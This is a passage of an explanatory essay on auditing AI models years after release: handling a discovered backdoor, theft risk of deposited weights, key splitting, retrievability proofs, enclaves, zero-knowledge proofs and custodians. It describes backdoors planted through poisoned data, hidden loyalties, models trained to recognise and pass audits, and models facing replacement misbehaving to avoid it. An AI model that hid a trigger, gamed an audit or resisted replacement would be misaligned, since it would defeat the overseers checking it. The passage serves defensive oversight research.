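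Doping is also fairly common. Westmattelmann and colleagues report that most estimates fall between 5 and 18 per cent, so a positive retest is not very surprising. Compromised models are probably much rarer, so false alarms would make up a larger share of positive results. Even in sport, more sensitive tests lead to new disputes. *Further Insights Into the Metabolism of LGD‐4033 in Human Urine* describes athletes who tested positive only for long-lasting metabolites and challenged the result, since the traces might have come from a contaminated supplement or close contact with another person. A developer could make a similar defence if auditors found a few poisoned pages in its data, and it might be true, because anyone who collects text from the web can collect poisoned pages unknowingly.

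Finding a compromised AI model years later can prevent harm if its code is still running or its successors are still in use. In that respect, a late discovery is more useful for AI than for sport, where taking away a medal corrects the record of a race that is over.

### What to do on the day

When anti-doping officials get a positive result from an old sample, the athlete can ask for a second sample to be tested, and the sport's federation suspends the athlete provisionally in the meantime. The IOC reallocates medals only after any appeals have finished. A developer could likewise take reversible measures quickly and leave permanent ones until others have confirmed the finding.

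A second team should check the finding on a separate copy of the deposit. It should also run the test on clean models of the same age, in case the new technique flags old models in general. Meanwhile, the developer should stop all routine deletion of logs, data and checkpoints, including those of later models.

The developer then has to work out which other models could be affected.

| Other model | How the compromise could have reached it | What to check first |
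|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned or compressed version | It started from the same weights | Whether the known trigger works |
| Successor trained on the old model's output | It learned from text the old model wrote | That text, and how the successor behaves in the same situations |
| Successor built with the old model's help | The old model wrote its training code or graded its answers | The code and the graders |
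| Another company's model | It learned from the same poisoned web pages | Whether its training data contain those pages |

Most of this depends on records made at the time. A company that never noted which model graded which answers will have to suspect all of them. The step in the last row also depends on companies sharing what they know. Banerjee and Aarne propose a centre, set up through the US Department of Homeland Security, where AI developers and security agencies could exchange information about threats. The centre could pass on the addresses of the poisoned pages.

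Withdrawing a retired model is easy unless some customers still use it. Withdrawing its successor could shut down a product with millions of users, so the developer may prefer to restrict the successor first, for instance by barring its use for writing security software while the checks continue. Customers who need a replacement should choose a model that isn't derived from the compromised one. If the developer published the weights, it can only warn people, because it can't recall the copies they downloaded.

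Users have to review what the model produced. A government department with 40,000 files of code written by the model, at 20 minutes a file, would need about 13,300 hours, or more than seven years of one person's work. If the trigger is a variable name that appears in 600 files, checking those would take 200 hours, or five working weeks. The department should start with them, then move on to the files that would do the most damage if they were faulty. It shouldn't use a model descended from the compromised one to help with the review.

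The developer therefore has to tell users what the trigger is, but publishing it at once would let criminals try it on systems that nobody has fixed yet. The developer could tell the operators of critical systems privately and give them a short deadline to fix their systems before telling everyone else.

Reviewers have no such shortcut when a loyalty has no trigger. They could take the most important questions the old model answered, such as which supplier to recommend, ask an unrelated model the same questions, and look closely at the answers that differ. Many of the differences will be innocent, but if the old model repeatedly favoured the same company where the other model did not, the department would know which contracts to reopen.

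## How much do extra copies raise the risk of theft?

If every holder of a full copy runs the same risk, two extra copies roughly triple the chance that somebody steals the model. A custodian that agrees to keep a model for ten years has to protect it from theft for that whole time. Encryption can remove most of the extra risk while the files are in storage. But auditors have to decrypt the weights to run them, and the risk is probably greatest then.

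### What a thief would get

A thief would want the weights most. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, explains that they are the product of everything a developer spends on training, which for GPT-4 was reportedly $78 million. A thief who has them needs only computers and a description of the model's architecture, which might be possible to infer from the weights. Running the model then costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The developer can't monitor the stolen copy or cut off its users. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, adds that a thief can remove the safety training.

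Checkpoints need the same protection as the final weights. A checkpoint saved in the last weeks of training may be nearly as capable as the finished model, and one saved before safety training has no safeguards for a thief to remove. RAND cites leftover checkpoints as an example of poorly guarded copies that thieves can exploit.

Developers scrape or buy much of their training data, so a good deal of it isn't secret. A rival would be more interested in the rest, such as reinforcement-learning tasks written by specialists, the graders, and the record of what the developer filtered out. The data may also include private conversations. If a thief published someone's questions to a chatbot about an illness, nobody could make them private again. Leaving the data out of the deposit would reduce this risk but not remove it, because models memorise some of their training data. Tlaie and Farrell (2025),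 in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, describe tests that try to reconstruct training examples from a model, and a thief with the weights could try the same.

The training code and settings are the hardest part to protect because they reveal the developer's methods. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) that a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal a method. Stealing a large model's weights requires moving terabytes of data, which somebody may notice, but a thief can memorize a method. A rival could also keep using the method in new models long after the stolen weights were out of date. Thiergart adds that knowing a company's methods would help an attacker sabotage its work.

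### How well guarded are the weights now?

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights and set out five security levels (SLs), each defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, with every copy tracked |
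| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Software that makes copying hard, approval by several people |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with engineers from leading AI companies, hopes to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

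Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, estimated informally in May 2025 that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3, and said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, with a few measures at Anthropic closer to SL4, such as letting only approved programs run. If these outside estimates are right, the companies could probably stop a criminal gang but not a major intelligence agency.

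Comparable estimates for outside evaluators are harder to find. A small testing organisation would struggle to meet SL4, which calls for a security team with experience of intelligence agencies. According to the same commentary, an unauthorised group gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access the company had given to a contractor. Gaining access to a model is much less serious than taking its weights, but RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. One was a Meta model that leaked in 2023, when the company was sharing it with approved researchers.

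RAND advises keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, and a deposit with an auditor goes against this advice. RAND warns that a company with otherwise thorough security can still have its weights stolen if there is a less secure copy elsewhere. Its examples from other industries closely resemble neglected deposits. Attackers got Uber's user data through backups, and somebody stole a government employee's laptop containing records on 17.5 million American veterans and service personnel.

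A well-funded custodian might guard stored weights better than the company that made them, because it has no customers to serve and can leave the disks unplugged in a vault. A developer has to keep its model online to sell it, and RAND doubts that anyone using standard methods can defend a system connected to the internet against a determined and capable state. The custodian would lose some of this advantage if it held every leading developer's models, because one break-in could then yield all of them.

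### An illustrative sum

Nobody knows the real chance of theft, so take 1 per cent a year for each holder. If the developer keeps the only copy for five years, the chance that somebody steals it is

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 0.049

or 4.9 per cent. If two custodians also hold full copies, thieves have three places to try in each of the five years:

1 − 0.99^15 ≈ 0.140

That is 14 per cent, nearly three times as high.

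The custodians can do much better by storing an encrypted copy and splitting the key among three of them, so that any two can rebuild it. This works because two points fix a straight line. Suppose the key is 7, and a line crosses the vertical axis at 7 and rises by 3 for every step to the right. The three custodians each receive one of the line's heights after one, two and three steps, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can redraw the line and see that it crosses the axis at 7. One custodian alone can draw a line through its point at any slope, so it can't tell where the real line crosses. Real systems use very large numbers and a special kind of arithmetic, but work in much the same way.

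A thief now has to breach at least two of the three custodians. Over five years the chance of that is

3 × 0.049² × 0.951 + 0.049³ ≈ 0.007

or about 0.7 per cent. The developer still has its own working copy, so the chance that somebody steals the model from somewhere is about 5.6 per cent. On these figures, the encrypted deposit adds 0.7 points to the developer's existing risk, while two full copies add 9.

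The calculation optimistically assumes that a breach at one custodian doesn't make a breach at another more likely. RAND notes that states find flaws in widely used software and exploit them in many operations, so custodians with the same software could fall to the same attack. Even a 0.2 per cent yearly chance that one flaw would expose all three custodians would raise the 0.7 per cent risk to about 1.7 per cent. It would hardly change the figure for three full copies, which is already high. Custodians that share a key should therefore buy their equipment from different suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues apply this principle to links between buildings, calling for two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers.

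A split key also makes it easier to lose the model by accident. The next table assumes each holder has a 1 per cent chance per year of losing its copy, or its share of the key, and leaves out copies held elsewhere. It also assumes the encrypted files survive, because custodians can safely keep several copies of a file that nobody can read without the key.

| Arrangement, over five years | Chance of theft | Chance of losing the model |
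|---|---|---|
| One full copy | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Three full copies | 14.0% | 0.01% |
| Key split, any two of three shares needed | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Key split, all three shares needed | 0.01% | 14.0% |
| Key split, any three of five shares needed | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Splitting the key so that any two of three custodians can recover it makes loss about 60 times as likely as keeping three full copies. Using five custodians would lower the risks of both loss and theft, if a developer could find five that it trusted. The 1 per cent figure may also be too low for an archive that has to last ten years, because organisations close, merge and forget what they hold. RAND's SL5 rules out any back-up method of recovering a lost key, because a thief could use it too. That rule makes sense for a company that can retrain its model, but it is dangerous for an archive meant to outlast the originals.

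The low figures for theft apply only while nobody is using the deposit. To run the model, the auditors have to rebuild the key and decrypt the weights in one place. If they do this for eight weeks a year, and those weeks are no riskier than keeping an ordinary unencrypted copy, the audits add about 0.8 percentage points over five years, which roughly doubles the risk from the deposit. But audits involve people, new software and busy machines, which may make them riskier. If each week is ten times as risky as a week of storing an unencrypted copy, the audits alone create a 7.5 per cent chance of theft over five years, higher than for the developer's own copy. The auditors' security could then matter more than the way the custodians store the key.

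### Safeguards, and what they cost the auditor

The simplest safeguard is to keep the disks offline. Isolation can fail when a network is in regular use. One of RAND's experts said that secret government networks, which are supposed to have no outside connection, communicate with the internet by accident about 300 times a year. RAND also cites a security company's count of 17 families of malicious software that used USB devices to cross between isolated networks and outside ones. A disk that sits unpowered in a vault avoids most of these problems, but it delays the auditor, since somebody has to fetch the disks and load them onto an isolated machine before work can start. The custodian also has to do this from time to time to check that the disks still work.

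Under the draft SL5 standard, any audit work that needs direct access to the weights, including retraining the model and studying its internal activity, takes place inside an isolated enclave in a single building. Only code that has passed testing and carries an approved digital signature can run there. Two people must authorise sensitive operations, and hardware limits how much data can leave. At a limit of 1 gigabyte a day, a thief would need about five and a half years to extract 2 terabytes of weights.

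These rules would make it hard for auditors to try new methods. An auditor may rewrite a program 20 times before it works, and if each version takes a day to approve, the auditor would wait about a month. The limit on outgoing data leaves plenty of room for a written report but very little for activations. If a layer produces 16,000 numbers for each token, at 2 bytes each, a gigabyte holds one layer's activations for about 31,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novella. The auditors would therefore have to do nearly all their analysis inside the enclave, which would need enough computing power to train their tools as well as run the model. The limit also would not stop anyone from leaving with a valuable method, because a description of it might be only a few sentences long.

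Tlaie and Farrell call on-site evaluation the preferred format but say it is currently unfeasible. They also describe an intermediate form of access, in which evaluators can run any process on a model but cannot copy the weights. A custodian could give auditors the same access and keep the weights in one building, so that no auditor takes a copy away.

Special chips could help by keeping the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the processor. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement. Thiergart and colleagues find that current chips fall short of what SL5 needs, partly because their makers don't claim to protect them against physical attack, which a custodian could face from burglars or its own staff.

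Another option is to give the weights to one custodian and the training data to another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this sort of compartmentalisation the most important principle for protecting methods. If each custodian has a 1 per cent chance of theft each year, the chance that thieves get both parts within five years is about 0.2 per cent, but the chance that they get at least one rises from 4.9 to 9.6 per cent because there are two places to rob. A thief who mainly wants to run the model needs only the weights, so the separation protects people whose information is in the training data more than it protects the model. An auditor can search the data without the weights, but tracing a suspicious answer back to particular examples requires both, so the custodians would have to bring their files together in the same secure room for that work.

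Finally, the developer could delay the deposit until the model is less valuable to a thief. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, describes a similar approach to publishing weights, in which more people gradually gain access as the developer learns about the risks. But with a one-year delay, the outside auditor gets the weights only after the period when most people use the model, and a dishonest executive has a year to delete the files. The developer could instead hand over encrypted files on release day and the key a year later. The custodian couldn't check in the meantime that the files contained the right model, and the developer could still withhold the key, though it would have to explain publicly why the key was missing.

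### Do old weights stop being dangerous?

Delaying the deposit makes sense only if weights become safer to share as they age. The argument for this is that a thief gains little from a model once anyone can download an equally good one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If that holds, and the custodian receives weights when they are a year old, open models would have caught up about eight months earlier. RAND agrees with the basic principle, since it sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model that is already public.

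The argument that model weights become less valuable to thieves as they age is fairly convincing for an ordinary chatbot. Old weights might still help an attacker find prompts that defeat the safeguards of the chatbot's successor, but a thief would gain far less from them than on release day. The argument is weaker for models with unusual and dangerous abilities. An average lag of four months doesn't mean that open models match every skill within four months, and their developers may deliberately hold back the most dangerous ones.

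The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working programs to exploit them, in some cases for less than $50 a run. In June 2026 Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5, with safeguards, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds. A thief with the weights could remove such safeguards.

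A model's cyber abilities may become somewhat less useful as people fix the flaws it can find. Its biological knowledge is likely to stay useful for longer, because software companies can release a fix in days, while new vaccines take much longer to develop and distribute. A model that could help somebody make a dangerous pathogen in 2026 might still be able to do so in 2036. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, models could plausibly make a jump in biological capability within six to twelve months, comparable to the one Mythos made in hacking.

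A fixed delay before relaxing security is therefore a poor rule. It would be better to compare the stored model with current open models on the specific abilities that make it dangerous, and to relax security only when a thief could get the same help from one of them. Even then, the custodian should keep protecting the rest of the deposit. A stolen method keeps its value until rivals discover it themselves, which may take much longer than four months, and private conversations stay private for as long as the people in them are alive.

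### The danger of having only one copy

A single holder can lose the model in a fire, destroy it on purpose, or alter it. Outsiders who hold a hash can detect alteration at almost no risk of theft, and they can also detect it under arrangements that create no outside copy. The main reason for extra copies is therefore to protect against destruction. This reason is strong for accidents, since three full copies cut the chance of loss from 4.9 per cent to almost nothing.

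The risk of deliberate destruction is harder to estimate. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a developer's leaders have tampered with a model and would wipe the only copy of the archive to hide it. Two full outside copies would preserve the evidence but raise the risk of theft by about 9 percentage points, so they are worth having only if losing the evidence would be at least about nine times as bad as having the weights stolen. An encrypted copy with a split key adds only 0.7 points before anyone decrypts it, so it is worth having even if the two losses are equally bad. These figures ignore accidents, which strengthen the case for extra copies, and misuse by custodians, which weakens it.

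Theft of an ordinary model would mostly hurt the developer's profits, while a hidden loyalty could affect everyone who relied on the model, so the encrypted deposit seems worthwhile. For a model that could help to cause an epidemic, theft might be far worse than losing the evidence, and even 0.7 points of added risk may be too much. But auditors don't have to run the model straight away, so the custodians could store the encrypted weights offline as soon as training ends and keep them encrypted until somebody has built a room secure enough to run them in.

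## Could later audits be done without outsiders holding copies?

Auditors could do much of their later work on files that never leave the developer, provided the developer keeps the files and allows the work. This would avoid most of the extra risk of theft. But if the developer deletes a model, auditors can re-examine it only if a copy is stored somewhere else, although nobody may need to open that copy for years.

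### An archive that the developer proves it still has

The developer could store its old models and data itself, and an outsider could regularly check that they still exist. In a proof of retrievability, the outsider does this by requesting unpredictable pieces of the file. Asking only for the file's hash each month would be a poor check, because the developer could save the hash, delete the file and keep sending the same answer.

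Before registering the file, the developer adds some spare data, calculated so that it can rebuild the whole from any 99 per cent of the result. It then cuts everything into small blocks, hashes each block, hashes those hashes together in pairs, and carries on until a single hash remains, which the auditor keeps. Each month the auditor picks, say, 500 blocks at random. The developer has to produce them, along with the intermediate hashes that link them to the one on record. If the developer has lost more than 1 per cent of the blocks, the chance that the auditor asks for at least one of the missing ones is at least

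1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993

A smaller loss may go unnoticed, but the developer can repair it from the spare data. With 4-kilobyte blocks, the developer sends about 2.5 megabytes per check, even for a 2-terabyte model. The developer can also encrypt the file before registering it, so that the auditor never sees the unencrypted weights. But the developer could then pass every check after losing the key, so somebody should also test the key from time to time.

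These proofs show that the developer still has the file it registered, but not what the file contains. A developer could register 2 terabytes of zeros and prove every month for 30 years that it still had them. For the proofs to be useful, an auditor has to examine the model on the day the developer registers it and compare it with the one customers use.

The proofs also reveal a deletion only after it has happened. If an executive wiped the archive the day after a check, nobody would notice for a month, and the auditors would have nothing left to examine.

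### What developers have promised

Some developers have said that they will keep old models, though not for auditors. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases to the public for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers future models that Anthropic uses significantly inside the company, which is important because the tampering in Forethought's coup scenario starts with internal models. Anthropic's reasons included research on old models, some users' attachment to them, the models' possible welfare, and tests in which models facing replacement misbehaved to avoid it, but Anthropic did not list checking for tampering as a reason.

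The commitment doesn't mention training data, so an auditor in 2031 might be able to run a 2026 model but not search for the documents that led to a suspicious behavior. The commitment also doesn't provide for outsiders to check that the weights still exist. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, points out in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the promise would end if the company shut down. He suggests a further commitment to make sure that somebody else would then take over the weights.

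Anthropic has gone further with Claude Opus 3. It retired the model in January 2026 but still offers it to paying subscribers, and to programmers on request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Auditors can therefore still query it, although an ordinary subscription gives them only black-box access. Anthropic doesn't promise the same for every later model, because the cost rises with the number of models kept available.

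OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has been less formal. When the company withdrew GPT-4, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that it would keep the weights on "a special hard drive" for future historians, as LatestLY reported. His post concerned one model and did not set a general policy. A company may also retire a model from one product and keep running it elsewhere. When OpenAI (2026) announced the retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it made no immediate change to the version that programmers use. An auditor can therefore infer very little from the word "retired" about whether the files still exist.

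### Sending the question to the data

If the files exist, auditors can examine them without holding copies. They write a program, the developer runs it on the private files, and the auditors get the results. OpenMined, a non-profit, makes free software called PySyft for this purpose.

EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, worked with OpenMined to try this on a private training set of more than 200,000 documents. The set combined general web text with documents about biology from the UK AI Security Institute. The evaluator wanted to know whether the set contained information about three fairly harmless microbes, which stood in for dangerous ones. The evaluator wrote and tested a keyword search using mock data, which had the same layout as the real data but invented contents. EleutherAI, acting as the developer, reviewed and approved the code before running it.

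The next table gives the results. Precision is the share of returned documents that concerned the microbe, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search found.

| Search term | Share of all documents returned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| subtilis (a soil bacterium) | 0.01% | 79% | 79% |
| RSV (a respiratory virus) | 0.03% | 11% | 60% |
| influenza | 0.03% | 21% | 57% |

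The search showed that the training set contained material on all three, which was the basic question, but it was less good at finding every document. For RSV, it missed four in ten of the relevant documents, and nearly nine in ten of its results were irrelevant. The organisers could work this out only because they already knew which documents were relevant. They concluded that evaluators should measure how well a search works before sending it, since that is hard to do on data they can't see.

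The searches returned about 60 documents in all, and EleutherAI inspected them and gave the evaluator only a summary. Not seeing the documents would seriously limit a search for poisoned data. An auditor could write a program to find near-identical posts from new accounts, but would usually have to read the posts to decide whether somebody had planted them. EleutherAI suggests that a developer could release small samples in such cases, though the developer would still choose what to release.

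The evaluator also had to trust that the code ran on the right data. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* says that evaluators need better assurance of this and leaves it for future work. Without that assurance, a dishonest developer could approve an auditor's program and run it on a cleaned copy of the data.

An earlier project protected individuals in the data with differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to each answer. According to OpenMined's *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, four outside researchers used it to study records of what people did on LinkedIn and the video site DailyMotion. The companies set a "privacy budget", and each question used up part of it. In the simplest version, if a question uses an amount ε of the budget, the noise in a count averages

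1 ÷ ε

Suppose an auditor has a total privacy budget of 1 and wants to ask 1,000 questions. Each question can use 0.001 of the budget, so each count will be off by about 1,000 on average. An error that large would hide the 250 poisoned documents that can plant a backdoor. Better accounting can reduce the error, but the method is designed to hide whether any one record is in the data, which may be what an auditor needs to find out.

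OpenMined argues that working remotely has advantages over holding a copy, because an auditor with a copy needs powerful computers and engineers to run the model, and the copy may come to differ from the version customers use. The expense is a real drawback, but the difference between versions matters much less in a re-audit, where the auditors want the old version. Remote work is also easier to repeat than on-site visits. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argues that secure rooms and tight limits on what people may ask are a poor basis for routine outside checks, which will need less bureaucracy and technical systems that work at scale.

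### Keeping the auditor's secrets too

A developer that approves every program learns how the auditors work. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls this a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs something the other wants to keep secret. The auditor needs the weights and training data, and the developer wants to be sure that the auditor stays within agreed limits, which may mean watching the tests.

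Bucknall and colleagues compare the danger to the Volkswagen scandal. Volkswagen's software detected official emissions tests from the car's speed, its running time, the air pressure and the position of the steering wheel, and changed how the engine ran during them. Volkswagen could do this because it knew the test procedure in detail. An AI developer that knows an auditor's questions could similarly train a model to pass the audit.

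A stored model is less exposed to this, because retraining it would change its hash. The developer could still train its next model against the method, so auditors who wanted to reuse the method would have a reason to keep it secret. A guilty developer could also recognise the one query that would expose it and find a reason to refuse. Bucknall and colleagues note that outside evaluations are voluntary, so evaluators have little power to insist.

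Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic's comment that it thought it could have made an early audit of one of its models more effective if it had known more about the auditors' approach. They reply that developers could instead give auditors more information about the model, even if the auditors then have to rediscover some things. This seems right if the auditors suspect the developer, but rather wasteful otherwise.

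An audit can run in a secure enclave, a part of a computer that keeps its contents encrypted in memory so that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read them. This can keep the developer's weights and the auditor's tests secret from each other. Before either side sends anything secret, the hardware produces a signed hash of the software it has loaded, and both sides check that it matches the program they agreed on. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, the auditor sends the tests, and only the agreed results come out. *Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) proposes publishing the results in a register so that users could confirm that the model they were using had passed.

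In 2024, Anthropic, the UK institute and OpenMined tested an enclave using GPT-2 (an old public model) and five rows from a biology dataset as harmless substitutes for the secrets. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the exercise took 28 minutes. The computers took only 71 seconds to move the files, run the test and return the results. People spent the rest of the time preparing the evaluation and agreeing on it, although they were all on the same call. Both organisations had to approve and sign the code, and the researcher could see the model's architecture.

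By August 2026 the method had worked with real confidential material. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests of a Gemini model in which the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The evaluation group AVERI used unpublished prompts from MLCommons, which makes benchmarks, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts. The US standards agency, NIST, is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' confidential information, and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

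These pilots dealt with prompts and answers. A re-audit would often need to retrain the model or read its activations, so the auditor's code would also contain the secret. If the developer had to read that code before approving it, it would learn the secret. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary who could see everything and assure each side that the other was behaving. The developer would have to give up some control to the intermediary, which may be harder to arrange than the technology.

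The auditor also has to trust whoever vouches for the hardware, though in principle not whoever owns the computers. The 2026 tests ran on Google's own cloud service, and an auditor who suspected Google's leadership would want another company to vouch for the hardware. A developer that keeps the machines in its own building could tamper with them physically. Trask and colleagues add that in a large cluster, the timing of messages between chips might reveal secrets about the model.

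### Proofs that hide the files

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct while hiding its inputs, could remove the need to trust any hardware. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) built ZkAudit, a system that applies these proofs to both the training and the audit. They argue that developers and users can rarely find a third party whom both trust with trade secrets. Depositing copies with an auditor would face the same problem.

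To make a proof, a program turns the computation into equations that hold only if every step is correct. Division with rounding is a simple example. In ZkAudit, b is the rounded result of a ÷ c if

2a + c = 2c × b + r

where r is at least 0 and less than 2c. To show that 17 ÷ 5 rounds to 3, the developer supplies r = 9, since 39 = 30 + 9. If it claimed that the answer was 4, r would have to be −1, which the rule forbids. The cryptography convinces the auditor that a huge number of such equations hold while hiding the values of a, b, c and r.

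ZkAudit works as follows:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to each training example. Like a hash, it fixes the example without revealing it.
2. A public source of random numbers sets the order in which training uses the examples.
3. The developer trains the model and, for each batch, proves that it updated the weights correctly.
4. It publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
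5. An auditor sends a function to run on the data and weights, such as a search for a copyrighted picture.
6. The developer runs the function and publishes the answer, with a proof that it used the committed files.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested this mainly on small image classifiers. The largest was MobileNet v2, which has about 3.5 million weights. Proving one training step on a single picture took between 47 and 328 seconds, depending on how precisely the system did its arithmetic, while checking the proof took a hundredth of a second. At those speeds, proving a single pass through one of their datasets, which has 8,144 photographs of cars, would take one machine between 4 and 31 days. On three datasets, the classifiers were at most 0.7 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones.

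The audits themselves could be cheap. Checking for copyrighted pictures among 1,020 photographs of flowers cost $108. Testing whether a film-recommendation system was ranking an item unfairly low cost between $0.42 and $10.59, depending on the precision. The most expensive audit, at $8,456, involved training the recommendation system twice to see how a change in its inputs or settings would have affected it.

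ZkAudit is attractive for re-audits because the auditor can choose the audit function years after training. But the developer must still have the files and be willing to run the function. The developer also sees the function, so the auditor can't keep its methods secret. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture and doesn't protect against poisoned data.

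Large language models remain far too big for the full procedure. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) calls a proof of the whole training process "prohibitively expensive" for such models. Its method instead proves only how well the finished model does on particular passages of text, by a measure the auditor defines, so the computation required doesn't depend on how long the training lasted. The proofs took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion, but these times cover only some of the model's operations.

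This kind of proof might already help answer a single well-chosen question, such as how likely the registered model was to write the faulty code in a bank's saved conversation. It would be much less useful for an open-ended search. At 131 seconds each, 100,000 prompts would take one machine about five months. The leading models are also many times larger than 13 billion weights.

### A sealed deposit

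The developer could also give outsiders an encrypted copy that nobody may open until an agreed date, such as three years after release, or an agreed event. The event might be the company's closure, a failed proof of retrievability, or public models matching the stored one on every dangerous ability.

Opening the deposit could mean giving auditors access or publishing the weights. Publication would allow the widest check. If the developer had published the model's hash when it released the model and recorded its safety tests inside a secure enclave, anyone could confirm that the public weights matched the hash and repeat the tests to see whether the original results were genuine. A developer tempted to test one model and sell another would know in advance when the public could detect the switch.

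Encryption can't enforce the schedule by itself, because somebody has to hold the key and decide when to use it. A developer with the key could withhold it, and custodians with shares of the key could act together to open the deposit early. A fixed date, such as 1 January 2030, also leaves less room for argument than an event, because lawyers could dispute for years whether public models had caught up on every dangerous ability.

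But a fixed date works better for giving auditors access in a secure room than for publishing the weights. Some weights stay dangerous for many years, so publication should depend on how the model compares with public models. The agreement also needs an emergency clause, so that a hospital that discovers sabotaged code in 2027 doesn't have to wait until 2030 for somebody to examine the model that wrote it.

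An enclave could check that the sealed file contains the right model. On the day of the deposit, it would decrypt the file, compare the hash of the contents with that of the model in use, and report only whether they match.

### How the alternatives compare

The table assumes that outsiders hold the keys to the sealed deposit and that auditors can use the outside copy at any time.

| Arrangement | Does it survive deletion by the developer? | Does it survive a refusal to cooperate? | Does it allow methods not foreseen today? | Does it create a new target for theft? |
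|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's archive with regular proofs | No, but outsiders notice the loss | No | Yes, if the developer lets auditors in | No |
| Questions or code sent to the developer's files | No | No | Yes, if the developer approves the code | Hardly, though results can leak secrets |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | No, though published proofs stay valid | No | In principle, but most are too slow for large models | No |
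| Sealed deposit | Yes | Yes, once the date or event arrives | Yes, after opening | Yes, but the files stay encrypted until then |
| Outside copy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first three arrangements all fail when the developer has something to hide, but they fail in different ways. The public can learn that an archive is missing, while a rejected query may look like an ordinary disagreement over trade secrets. Better enclaves and faster proofs would make these arrangements more useful with a willing developer, but would not give auditors anything to examine after a deletion.

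Combining two of the arrangements would cover most of the gaps. Auditors could do their routine work in an enclave at the developer's premises, while custodians held a sealed copy that opened only if the developer failed a proof of retrievability or refused an audit. The custodians would rarely have to risk decrypting the weights. An executive who deleted the archive to avoid an investigation would trigger one, because the developer would then fail the proof. The agreement would have to specify how many days of delay count as a refusal, since a developer that wanted to keep auditors out would be more likely to stall than to refuse outright.

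## Who could be trusted to hold the copies, and on what terms?

No single organisation looks like a safe custodian for the weights and training data of a leading model. The groups that know most about examining such models rely on developers' goodwill, and the bodies best at guarding secrets belong to governments, which may want to use the models themselves. It would be safer to split the key to a sealed copy among several kinds of body and leave the auditing to somebody else. Developers have announced no such arrangement. In late 2026 they let a few outsiders work in their offices for weeks or months, but the terms reported so far don't include a right to keep weights or data.

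### The candidates

The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Custodian | Independence from the developer | Skill with AI models | Security | Staying power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit evaluator | Needs the developer's goodwill | High | Probably limited | Depends on donors |
| Commercial auditor | Often does other business with it | Varies | Good for ordinary trade secrets | Good, barring scandal or takeover |
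| Government AI institute | High, though ministers can direct it | High | Can use state facilities | Uncertain |
| National laboratory | High, though it may want the model | Moderate | Very good | Decades |
| Court or notary | High | Low | Good for keys, poor for weights | Very good |
| Several bodies jointly | High, if no government controls most of them | Can hire it | Good while the files stay encrypted | Survives the loss of a member |

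The United States and Britain both have government institutes that test AI models. OpenAI reported that in 2025 the American institute, CAISI, combined ordinary software flaws with AI flaws in ChatGPT Agent to produce an attack that worked about half the time. The company fixed the flaws within one business day. But institutes are less permanent than states. Both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025, and a ten-year storage period would include at least two American presidential elections.

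Skilled testers can also make security mistakes. OpenAI has described a test that Irregular, a commercial security tester, was supposed to run without internet access. Irregular set it up wrongly, and the models got online. A custodian that made a similar mistake while running a deposited model could lose the weights.

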